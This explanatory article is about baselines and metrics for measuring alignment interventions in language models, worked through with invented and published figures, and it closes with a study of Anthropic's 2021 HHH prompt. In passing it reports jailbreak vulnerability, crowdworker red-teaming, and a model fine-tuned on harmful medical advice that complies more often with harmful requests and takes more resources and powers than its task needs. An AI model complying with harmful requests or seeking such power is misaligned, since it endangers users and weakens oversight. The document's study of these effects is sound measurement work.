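# Base, instruction-tuned and prompted models as reference points for measuring alignment interventions

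## The models used as reference points

Alignment researchers try to change how language models behave, for instance to make them more truthful or less willing to help with a crime. They report the effect of such a change (the intervention) as a difference between the altered model and a reference point, or baseline, which is another model or condition. Five baselines are common: a base model with only pretraining; the same base model with a helpful prompt; an instruct model, which has been further trained to follow instructions; an instruct model whose prompt asks for the desired behaviour; and a matched control, which gets the same training as the treated model except for one component. The same intervention can look large against one baseline and negligible against another, even when both comparisons are done correctly.

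These models behave differently even before any intervention. Suppose someone types, "My landlord has kept my deposit and ignores my emails. What can I do?" A bare base model receives only those words and continues them. Because sentences like these often open forum posts, the model is likely to write more of the post instead of an answer, such as "I moved out in March and left the flat spotless. Has anyone been through this?"

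When a short description of a patient adviser and two sample questions with good answers come before the request, the same base model gives usable advice, which is to write to the landlord, set a deadline, and then go to the small claims court. It may then make up the next tenant's question, since a page of questions and answers usually has another one. An instruct model needs no such preparation. It lists some steps, may ask which country the tenant lives in, offers to draft the letter, and stops. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, gives a real example in which the base version of Ministral-3-3B, a small open model, continued a request as text, while the instruct version answered it.

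Suppose the intervention is extra training on legal advice, and the score is the share of replies that name a lawful next step. The bare base model will score close to zero, mostly because it doesn't reply. Almost any training that gets it to reply would raise the score, including training on cooking questions.

### How the models come about

Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, starts from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

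Many developers now add midtraining, which keeps the pretraining objective but uses a smaller, selected dataset with a lot of maths and code, often including text formatted as instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) defines it by size, with amounts of compute and data between those of the other two phases. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, define it by purpose, namely better data, an adjusted learning schedule and a longer context.

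The vagueness matters because midtraining changes a model a great deal. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 23.5 on maths benchmarks after pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens, and 59.8 after midtraining on another 100 billion. Its average then fell to 54.4 after a stage that lengthened its context. All three checkpoints are base models in the ordinary sense, so "compared with the base model" doesn't specify which one a researcher used.

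A single checkpoint can also be unrepresentative. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models on six open models, describes one such case in the 3.7-billion-parameter model. Early in midtraining, its score on MMLU-Pro (a test of broad knowledge) dropped by about 28 points and its score on GSM8K (school maths problems) by about 15, with no matching spike in the training loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team evaluated. Anyone who used the bad checkpoint as a reference would have credited their method with a gain that a little more ordinary training also produced.

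Everything after this is called post-training. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies next-token prediction to requests paired with good responses. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this; the SFT set for Olmo 3's instruct models has over two million. SFT shows the model what a response looks like but doesn't rank one acceptable response above another, which preference training does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict those rankings by scoring responses, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score highly, with a limit on how far each update can go. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.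 Recent recipes also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer.

Developers combine these steps in different orders. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. For its largest model, the K2 Team first used reinforcement learning to train five copies, each on a different area, such as search or tool use. It then merged the copies' weights and did SFT last. Two models labeled "instruct" may therefore share very little training.

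### Which question goes with which reference

| Reference | Question | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Bare base model | What has changed since pretraining, all told? | Replying in the expected format counts as improvement |
| Prompted base model | What did training add beyond what a prompt can elicit? | A weak prompt makes training look strong |
| Instruct model | Does the method improve on standard practice? | The two models usually differ in much besides the method |
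| Prompted instruct model | Does the method beat simply asking? | The answer depends on the wording of the request |
| Matched control | What did this one ingredient cause? | One pair of runs can differ by chance |

The bare base model is the right reference point for measuring an intervention's total effect, including the effect of learning the response format. For most alignment claims the format effect is a nuisance, and one remedy is to familiarize every model with the format before comparing them. To compare base models on multiple-choice questions about how an AI system should act, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the models' midtraining. This made a low score less likely to reflect unfamiliarity with picking an option.

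The score of a prompted base model depends on how well the prompt is written. A better prompt might have got more out of the same weights, so the score is only a lower bound on what prompting can reach, and the gain credited to training is an upper bound. A researcher who puts far more effort into the training data than into the prompt will tend to overstate the effect of training. A prompted base model is still a better reference than the bare model, because it removes the part of the gain that any reasonable prompt would have produced. Ouyang and colleagues used the bare model, the prompted model and an SFT model as references.

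The instruct model represents what people would otherwise deploy, which changes over time. Beating an instruct model from 2022 is therefore little evidence of an improvement on standard practice in 2026. An intervention in pretraining may do worse than a full round of post-training and still be worth having, if its effect adds to what post-training does. Testing this requires comparing standard post-training plus the intervention with standard post-training alone. Comparing the intervention alone with a finished instruct model can't show whether the effects add.

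Using the prompted instruct model as the reference point compares training with adding a sentence or two of text. If a developer can get the same behaviour by writing "say so when you are unsure" into the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), there has to be some other reason to train it in. Perhaps the trained behaviour lasts better through long conversations, or persists when a user asks for the opposite. Those claims are reasonable, but a higher rate of the behaviour in ordinary use doesn't establish them, so they need their own measurements.

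### Why an official instruct model is not a matched control

A developer's base model and its instruct model differ in data, compute, chat format and training objectives, so comparing their test results does not isolate the effect of alignment training.

Olmo 3's developers publish every stage of training, so readers can see what separates the base model from the instruct model. At 7 billion parameters, the differences include two million SFT examples, about 260,000 preference pairs, a round of reinforcement learning, a chat format and new vocabulary items for calling tools. The instruct model's SFT starts from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before answering, rather than from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues tested an intermediate version of the instruct model and found an average benchmark score of 47.8 with this starting point and 44.5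 without it. Those 3.3 points come from reasoning data, which few people would think to include under "instruction tuning".

The amount of extra training can be large too. According to the K2 Team, *K2-Horizon*'s largest model gets 330 billion tokens of SFT, more than three times as many as in all of Olmo 3's midtraining. The team also scored several sizes of Qwen3.5, a model family from Alibaba, as base and post-trained models with the same evaluation code. At 9 billion parameters, the base model averaged 80.4 on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, and the post-trained model averaged 89.9. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, the score fell from 89.2 for the base model to 80.2 after post-training. Both differences may be real, but this comparison alone can't attribute either one to preference training, SFT or safety data. Sometimes the base model isn't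 public, as with Qwen 3 32B, one of the models that Ettinger and colleagues compare with theirs.

A matched control avoids this because the researcher trains two models through the same stages with the same settings and changes only one thing. Tice and colleagues did so with 6.9-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion. They varied the amount and kind of text about AI systems in the training data, then put all the models through identical SFT and DPO. If the final models behave differently, the text about AI is the likely cause.

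Two models that are meant to differ in one ingredient of their training data can also differ in how much text they saw or how much of it was repeated. For the version without AI-related text, Tice and colleagues removed about 9% of the pretraining data and replaced it by repeating documents they had kept, so the total stayed at 500 billion tokens but fewer of them were unique. For the versions with synthetic documents, they added 5 billion tokens to the total, so the control saw about 1% less text. I would not expect either difference to overturn a large effect, but someone would have to check whether it could overturn a small one.

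Neither detail seems likely to overturn a large effect. For a small one, somebody would have to check.

Matching also works at later stages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their starting checkpoints, one of which had received special midtraining. Both runs use the same random seed and the same prompts in the same order, and they include only prompts on which each starting checkpoint sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The mean reward was 0.308 for the midtrained model and 0.295 for the other. Format explains little of this difference. Malformed outputs receive zero reward, and they made up 0.34% of outputs from the model without midtraining, against 0.03% from the midtrained one. If the extra malformed outputs had received the average reward, the gap of 0.013 would have shrunk by about 0.001.

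Matched controls are expensive to train. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, or about $40,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. That probably explains why researchers so often use official instruct models in place of controls, and why many matched experiments have only one control. One may be too few. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained with the same published SFT and DPO recipe but different random seeds are vulnerable to different jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). If a treated model withstands a jailbreak that works on its control, the seed may be the reason. Training several controls with different seeds shows how much difference to expect from chance.

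### What to hold equal

Even with a well-chosen reference model, researchers will mismeasure an intervention's effect if they test the reference differently from the treated model. Both models have to answer the same questions, and ideally neither has trained on them. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test or validation sets from some benchmarks in popular collections of training data. Removing them lowered some scores markedly and did not change others. Question format also matters, because a model that favours whichever option comes first would look aligned or misaligned by accident. Tice and colleagues therefore asked every question in eight formats, combining four wordings with both orders of the two options.

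The chat template is harder, because treating every model identically can be unfair. A template is the fixed layout, with special markers, that separates the user's words from the model's. An instruct model has encountered those markers many thousands of times in training, while a base model may never have encountered them. It makes sense to keep the content of the request the same, give each model a layout it can handle, and report both layouts. Ettinger and colleagues midtrained small test versions on instruction data with and without the markers. The GSM8K score was 49.43 without the markers and 0 with them; with a template in ordinary text, it was 46.02. The models trained with the markers had started to output them, and the team attributes the drop mainly to the answer-extraction program, which could no longer find the answers.

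When a score looks odd, that program, the answer parser, may be at fault. In the K2 Team's measurements, the smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 27.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, as a base model and 11.6 after post-training. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25. Forgetting science can't easily push a score that far below chance, but giving answers the parser can't read can. A mismatch between a model and the whole test set-up can also lower scores. Ettinger and colleagues measured 16.1 on a competition maths test for Rnj-1, whose developer reports 43.3. The model tended to write code even when the task didn't call for it, and their set-up didn't run code on such tasks. They left the model out of their comparison.

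Sampling settings include the temperature (how strongly sampling favours the most probable next tokens), the maximum response length and the number of attempts. Ettinger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens for their main evaluations, and acknowledge that some competing models would probably score higher with a longer limit. They also repeated their evaluations to measure how much scores vary. The standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 points on GPQA and about 0.2 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The difference between two single runs on GPQA therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 times the square root of two), so a reported gain of two points could easily be noise on GPQA but not on MMLU.

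Open-ended responses need a judge, either a person or another language model. The same judge, with the same instructions, has to assess both sides of the comparison. If a judge favours long responses and the intervention makes responses longer, the win rate rises whether or not the advice got any better. Automatic judges can also fail to produce usable scores. Ettinger and colleagues ran AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model picks the better of two responses, on an instruct model from the K2 Team's previous generation. Their software could not parse the judge's output, so they left that cell of the table blank.

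## How one result gives several percentages

Suppose four models answer the same 200 questions, and a judge marks each answer as aligned or misaligned. The share of misaligned answers is 60% for a base model, 40% for the same model with a helpful prompt, 20% for an instruct model, and 10% for a treated model, which has had some new alignment training. A researcher could truthfully say that the treated model is less misaligned by 10 percentage points, 50 points, 50%, 75% or 83%, or could count the aligned answers instead and report an improvement of 125%.

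### Points, percentages and odds

Let t be the treated model's rate of misaligned answers and r the rate of the reference model. The usual formulas are:

- Difference in points: t − r
- Relative change: (t − r) / r
- Odds ratio: [t / (1 − t)] / [r / (1 − r)]

For the invented models they give these results:

| Reference | Misaligned answers | Fall in points | Relative fall in misaligned answers | Relative rise in aligned answers | Odds of a misaligned answer fall by a factor of |
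|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 50 | 83% | 125% | 13.5 |
| Prompted base | 40% | 30 | 75% | 50% | 6 |
| Instruct | 20% | 10 | 50% | 12.5% | 2.25 |

The difference in percentage points is the easiest to interpret because it is the net number of answers per hundred that changed. It is the same size whether one counts good answers or bad ones.

Relative change, however, depends on whether misaligned or aligned answers are counted. Against the instruct model, misaligned answers fall by half, from 20% to 10%, while aligned answers rise by an eighth, from 80% to 90%. Both figures describe the same 200 answers. Similarly, Tice and colleagues report a fall in misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, which is 80% fewer misaligned answers or 65% more aligned ones. A relative change is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which outcome it refers to.

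The odds of a misaligned answer are the number of misaligned answers for each aligned one. The base model's 60% becomes 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the treated model's 10% becomes 10 to 90, or about 0.11, so the base model's odds are 13.5 times the treated model's. Counting aligned answers instead of misaligned ones simply inverts this ratio, to 1/13.5. Odds ratios can also be multiplied across successive comparisons. The prompt cuts the base model's odds by a factor of 2.25, the treated model's odds are lower than the prompted model's by a factor of 6, and 2.25 times 6 is 13.5.

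The drawback of an odds ratio is that people read it as a ratio of rates. Between the base model and the treated model, the odds fall by a factor of 13.5, but the rate falls by a factor of 6. The two ratios are close only when both rates are small. Using odds instead of percentage points can also change how two effects compare. Prompting the base model lowers misalignment by 20 points and going from the instruct model to the treated model lowers it by 10, but both steps reduce the odds by the same factor.

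The choice of reference has a similar effect in real data. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned an open 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and trained a matched control on correct answers to the same questions. Kaplan then gave 35 harmful requests to these two models and the unmodified one. The unmodified model complied with 13% of them, the control with 21%, and the model trained on harmful advice with 38%. That last rate is nearly three times the unmodified model's but 1.8 times the control's. The control is the better reference for the effect of the harmful advice, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. With so few requests, however, the 8-point difference between the two references could be due to chance.

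### The share of the gap recovered

Some methods aim to get part of the benefit of post-training more cheaply, for instance by steering a base model's choice of words without changing its weights. Their developers often want to know how far the method gets towards the instruct model, and for that they need two references:

share of the gap recovered = (method − lower) / (upper − lower)

The lower reference is the model one starts from, and the upper reference is the one to match. Suppose 60% of the bare base model's answers are misaligned, compared with 40% for the prompted base model and 20% for the instruct model, and a steering method brings the base model down to 30%. With the instruct model as the upper reference, the method closes (30 − 60) / (20 − 60), or 75%, of the gap from the bare base model, but (30 − 40) / (20 − 40), or 50%, of the gap from the prompted base model. Counting aligned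 answers gives the same shares. A share can also exceed 100%. If the method brought misaligned answers down to 10%, the share would be 125% with the bare base model as the lower reference.

The formula is common in work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits it to Burns and colleagues (2023), who called it "performance gap recovered". The lower reference is the weak model that supplies the labels, and the upper reference is the strong model trained on correct labels. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) applies the formula to reasoning and also uses a weaker teacher as the lower reference. Recovering 75% of the gap in such a study is not comparable with recovering 75% of the gap between a base model and its own instruct version.

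In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) publish scores for base, instruct and steered models side by side, so readers can calculate the shares. Their method uses a second model to score the base model's candidate next tokens, and steers the choice only where the base model is uncertain. They tested it on HEx-PHI, which has 330 harmful instructions, and AlpacaEval, which has 805 ordinary requests. They scored the answers with Skywork, a reward model whose scores can be negative, and had GPT-4o rate answers to 100 requests from each set on a scale from 1 to 10.

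On HEx-PHI, Skywork's average score for Llama-3.2-3B was −23.34 for the base model, 4.14 for the instruct model and 0.95 for the steered base model. The steered model had therefore gained 24.29 out of a possible 27.48, or 88% of the gap. GPT-4o's averages for the same three models were 1.53, 9.04 and 5.33, which makes the share 51%. The same calculation for the other models and requests gives:

| Base model | HEx-PHI, Skywork | HEx-PHI, GPT-4o | AlpacaEval, Skywork | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o |
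|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 129% | 209% | 221% | 107% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83% | 123% | 113% | 116% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 51% | 59% | 67% |

Relative change would make no sense for some of these scores. Dividing Llama's gain of 24.29 by its starting score of −23.34 gives −104%, so a large improvement would look like a fall. Even with positive scores, the result would depend on the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scale. Adding 30 to every Skywork score would alter every relative change but no share of the gap.

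Hu and colleagues describe the two judges' trends as largely consistent. Both judges rate the steered model above the base model in every case, and they agree on whether it overtakes the instruct model in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Qwen3-4B on harmful requests, where the steered model scores above the instruct model under one judge and below it under the other. The judges agree much less on the sizes of the shares. GPT-4o's single score had to cover harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, so the two judges' scores may measure somewhat different things.

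The percentages also disagree because some gaps are small. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o rated Qwen3-1.7B at 6.66 as a base model and 6.95 as an instruct model, a gap of 0.29 on a ten-point scale. If the steered model's average had been just 0.1 lower, the share of the gap it recovered would have dropped from 107% to 72%. Hu and colleagues also tested dense steering, which intervenes at every token. For Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, it recovers 95% of the gap according to Skywork's scores and 2% according to GPT-4o's, which were 7.17 for the base model, 7.18 with dense steering and 7.62 for the instruct model.

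The lower reference in all these comparisons is close to a bare base model. Hu and colleagues deliberately gave the base models a minimal template and note that better prompts might improve alignment further. Some of Llama's recovered gap may therefore come from getting the model to answer at all. When asked how to wrap a present neatly, the base model replied that the problem was like one in calculus. If the steered score stayed the same, a higher score for the lower reference would reduce shares below 100% and increase those above it.

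### Win rates

Many evaluations of open-ended answers only record preferences. A judge sees two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties usually counting as half. A win rate of 50% means no overall difference, so 60% is a modest advantage, not a 60% improvement. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the answers are. If every answer improves by a barely noticeable amount, a careful judge could prefer the new model every time.

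The opponent matters as much as any other reference does: Ouyang and colleagues report win rates of 85% and 71% for the same InstructGPT model, against GPT-3 without and with a prompt. To put results against different opponents on one scale, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every model a strength s and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

p = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

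It follows that the log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal s_A − s_B. Unlike win rates, differences in strength can be added. Suppose a treated model beats an instruct model in 60% of comparisons, and the instruct model beats a prompted base model in 75%. The odds are 1.5 and 3, so the log-odds are 0.405 and 1.099. Their sum, 1.504, corresponds to odds of 4.5 and a predicted win rate of 82% for the treated model over the prompted base model.

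Elo ratings, used in chess, are the same model on another scale. The rating difference is 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)), so a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In the example, the steps are 70 and 191 points, for a total of 261.

The addition works only if one number per model predicts the judge's choices. It fails when preferences are non-transitive, for instance when a judge prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in comparisons between 20 models on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences within four sets of three models were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of requests. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%. The inconsistencies were most common when the models were close in quality. They were partly due to position bias, where the judge's choice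 depends on which answer comes first, but some remained on requests where the order made no difference.

Averaged over all the requests, Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles between models, only smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry predictions. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each beat the other 50% of the time, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the observed rate was 72%. This error of about 33 Elo points is small compared with the gap implied by an 85% win rate, but as large as many of the improvements that developers report. Rankings were less stable. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the common opponent, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout.

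Better instructions for the judge have not solved the problem. Xu and colleagues found that a checklist helped slightly, while asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made non-transitive preferences more common. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes filtering inconsistent preferences out of the data used to train judges, describes the gains from such prompts as limited. Both papers study judges that are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

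A badly matched opponent wastes comparisons even when preferences are transitive. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on 750 requests, using each model in turn as the common opponent. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 of the requests, so those requests gave no information about how the others differ. Mid-ranked opponents produced the rankings closest to the one from comparing every pair. Detecting a true 55% win rate between two models takes about 617 requests on which the two models' results against the common opponent differ, while detecting a 75% win rate takes 23. With o3 as the opponent, getting 617 such requests takes about 1,372 requests in total, more than the benchmark has. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend against using a common opponent when there are three or fewer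 models or when there is a natural baseline. Most alignment interventions have a natural baseline, so comparing directly with it is usually better than using a chain of win rates.

### Error bars

A model that answers 200 questions would probably get a slightly different score on another 200 of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the standard way to express this uncertainty. For a rate p measured on n independent questions, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, most of the evaluation literature has reported scores without error bars.

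The invented instruct and treated models gave 20% and 10% misaligned answers, with standard errors of 2.8 and 2.1 points. If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 3.5 points. The interval for the 10-point fall would be about 3 to 17 points.

But the two models answered the same questions, and the same ones were probably difficult for both. Suppose 16 of the treated model's 20 misaligned answers are to questions on which the instruct model also failed. The training then fixed 24 misaligned answers and introduced 4 new ones. A paired analysis takes the difference on each question and computes the standard error from those differences, which is 2.5 points here. This narrows the interval to between 5 and 15 points without adding questions.

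Repeating each question helps too, because a model can answer differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test can detect a difference between two typical models that each solve about half of the problems only if their scores differ by at least 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging can't remove the noise due to the choice of questions, so even a thousand answers to ten questions are weak evidence of how a model would do on other questions.

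Different wordings of the same question are not independent questions, so the analysis has to treat them as a group. Suppose the 200 questions were 25 questions in eight wordings each, and each model behaved the same way on all eight. The standard error would be 2.8 times as large, and the 10-point fall would have a margin of error of 14 points either way. Miller found a threefold increase in the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. If the base model's result ranges from 35% to 50% across reasonable prompts, an error bar around the 40% from one prompt leaves out most of the uncertainty.

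Error bars over questions don't cover differences between training seeds either. Kaplan checked for these with a self-interest test, which measures how often a model declines resources or powers that its task does not require. The share of aligned answers from the model trained on harmful medical advice was 12.1 points below the control's with one seed and 12.4 points below with another. The test settings mattered far more. The gap was 43 points when he switched off step-by-step reasoning in the same models, without changing their weights.

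Kaplan also sampled every model twice and compared the two samples. The true difference is zero, but the samples typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest test. Any reported change of that size needs a similar check before anyone tries to explain it.

### When ratios become unstable

Kaplan asks how to interpret a study in which misaligned answers rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, a relative increase of 125%. If each model gave 1,000 answers, the count rose from 4 to 9. Another run of the reference model could easily produce 2 or 6 misaligned answers instead of 4, which would make the relative increase 350% or 50%. The difference of 0.5 percentage points is more stable, and its unpaired interval, from about −0.2 to 1.2, includes zero, so there may have been no change.

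Shares of the gap have the same weakness when the two references are close together, because calculating the share divides any error in a score by the gap. The invented steering method's 30% has a standard error of 3.2 points on 200 questions. That becomes 8 points of the share when the gap is 40 points and 16 when it is 20, not counting errors in the references. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), an uncertainty of 0.9 points in accuracy becomes 4.2 points of the share.

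The intervals can be wide in reasoning studies. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, report that one method recovers 90.5% of a 9.3-point gap on 120 competition problems, with an interval from 77% to 109%. The shares recovered on the two halves of the problem set were 92.1% and 87.7%, and the interval for the difference ran from −32 to +41 points. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports accuracy rather than shares in its main text because the variation in shares between weak models was uninformative. The share is meaningless when the lower reference scores higher than the upper one, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid in that case.

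Scores close to the maximum cause a different problem, called a ceiling effect. The invented instruct model already gives 80% aligned answers, so training can raise its score by at most 20 points, or 25%. The base model starts at 40% and could gain up to 150%. A method tested on the instruct model will therefore look weak by this measure even if it removes most of the remaining failures. Ceiling effects can also make real improvements hard to detect. With reasoning on, Kaplan's unmodified model gave aligned answers to 96% of the self-interest questions, and the smallest change his test could reliably detect was about 3 points. An intervention that halved the remaining misaligned answers would raise the score by only 2 points. Halving the smallest detectable change would require four times as many independent questions.

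### Converting one figure into another

Suppose a developer claims that a new model is "40% less misaligned" than the instruct model. If this is a relative change and the instruct model's rate was 20%, the new rate is 12%, a fall of 8 points. The rate of aligned answers has then risen by 10%, from 80% to 88%, and the odds of a misaligned answer have fallen by a factor of about 1.8. If the instruct model's rate was 0.5%, the same claim describes a fall of 0.2 points. If the developer meant 40 percentage points, the instruct model's rate must have been at least 40%. To convert between these figures, readers need to know the reference model's score, which outcome the score counts, and whether the change is in points or relative to the reference.

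Restating the claim against the base model requires the base model's rate on the same questions, with the same judge and comparable settings. If that rate was 60%, the new model's 12% is an 80% reduction, and the drop of 48 percentage points is 120% of the gap between the base and instruct models. If prompting lowered the base model's rate to 40%, the reduction from the prompted rate would be 70%.

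Two standard errors are enough to calculate an unpaired confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores. The narrower paired interval also requires the question-by-question results or the correlation between the two models' scores. An interval for a share of the gap also has to include the uncertainty in both reference scores.

Some figures can't be converted into others. If a paper reports the share of the gap closed without the underlying scores, readers can't calculate the difference in points or the relative change. A win rate can be converted to log-odds or Elo points, but not to a rate of misaligned answers, because the judge didn't record whether either answer was misaligned.

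## Anthropic's prompted base model of 2021

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a base model with a suitable prompt could serve as a baseline for alignment. They defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, or "HHH". Training on human feedback is complex and potentially expensive, so they wanted to reserve such techniques for goals that easier methods could not reach. They started with a prompt to find out which goals those were.

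The prompt contains 14 invented conversations between a person and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words in total. Two of the authors wrote it ad hoc, before any of the evaluations existed, and did not tune it. The GitHub user jareddk published the text as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. In one conversation, someone asks about the 1996 election in Bangladesh. The assistant recommends looking it up, but the person has no internet access, so it gives what it remembers and asks them to check it. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation.

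The team tried the prompt on base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 400 billion tokens. Four years later, the smaller Olmo 3 model received more than ten times as many tokens, so the exact results are outdated, but the problems with the reference points still apply.

### What the prompt changed

For the first test, the authors wrote about 200 comparisons, some 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. Each consists of a request and two ready-made responses, one better than the other. The model writes nothing. It scores a point when it gives the better response the higher value of

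log [P(response | request) / P(response)]

The division matters because responses differ in length, and a short or commonplace one would otherwise win simply by being likely in any context.

The prompt raised accuracy, more so in larger models. It helped even on the harmlessness questions, which have no counterpart in the 14 conversations. The models did best on honesty, which the authors found a bit ironic because they made things up in conversation. The honesty questions partly measure knowledge, so a more capable model scores higher even if it is no more honest.

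TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its designers chose them so that larger models would do worse. Models trained to imitate the HHH prompt's effect did slightly better on it than the bare models at the largest sizes. Askell and colleagues mention that a prompt made of TruthfulQA examples improved scores much more than their own did. The HHH prompt was therefore far from the best possible prompt for this test.

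To measure toxicity, Anthropic took 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic sentence openings, sampled 25 short continuations of each, and scored the continuations with an automatic detector. Without the prompt, larger models were more toxic. The prompt reduced toxicity, and on the toxic openings it did so more for larger models.

In this comparison, the bare models received only the opening of the sentence, while the prompted models received it inside a request to finish the sentence in a non-toxic way, followed by the start of a reply that promised a harmless completion. Some of the reduction may therefore come from that request and not from the 14 conversations. Giving a base model the request without the conversations would have separated the two effects.

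Anthropic's researchers did catch another confound. The prompted models tended to continue past the completed sentence and write the person's next message, typically a thank-you. These friendly additions lowered average toxicity by more than the prompt itself did, so the researchers stopped the models from producing them.

### Why size matters for the comparison

Larger models are better at in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from the input without any change to the weights. Askell and colleagues think this is why the prompt's benefit grew with model size, because a large model can infer from a few conversations what kind of assistant to imitate, including in situations the conversations don't cover. The prompt seemed to confuse small models.

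A prompted base model is therefore harder to beat at large sizes. Suppose a training method brings both a small and a large model to 80% on some test. The prompt alone takes the small model from 50% to 52% and the large one from 55% to 70%. Training adds 30 and 25 points over the bare models, which suggests that it works about equally well at both sizes, but it adds 28 and 10 points over the prompted models. A researcher who tested only the small model would have good evidence that training beats prompting at that size, but little reason to expect the same margin at a larger one.

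### The test that a bare base model could not take

Contractors also compared the models about 6,000 times in live conversations. Two models answered each message, and the contractor picked the more helpful and honest reply. The team tested the full prompt on models of five sizes. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, they also tested a short prompt with a single example conversation.

Every model in these tests either had a prompt or was trained to imitate one. Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that a completely unprompted model would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or to produce the stop sequence, a fixed string that told the software a reply was over. Without that string, the model would have gone on to write the contractor's next message, and its win rate would mostly have measured formatting.

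The earlier tests avoided this problem because they needed only the probabilities of ready-made text or a continuation of up to 20 tokens, which any base model can supply. So a bare base model can be a usable reference for some measurements in a paper but not others.

The weakest model compared with the fully prompted one was therefore the same model with one example conversation in its prompt. The full prompt won 56% of these comparisons at 13 billion parameters and 53% at 52 billion. These figures measure what 13 more conversations add for a model that can already hold a dialogue, so they don't show that prompting hardly matters. The first conversation probably made a much larger difference, but nobody could measure it. The paper nevertheless lists among its contributions that people significantly prefer prompted models, and cites these tests, none of which included an unprompted model.

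The contractors may also have missed real differences. The 52-billion-parameter model beat the 200-million one 84% of the time but the 13-billion one only 55% of the time. Askell and colleagues doubt that the two largest models were equally good. They blame the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

Anthropic's next study of the prompt used the one-conversation version as its control. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to make models behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. They call the control a "plain" language model, although it needed the example conversation to work as a chat partner. The model with the full HHH prompt was not significantly harder to attack than this control at any size. At 52 billion parameters, it was slightly more harmful than the control by one measure.

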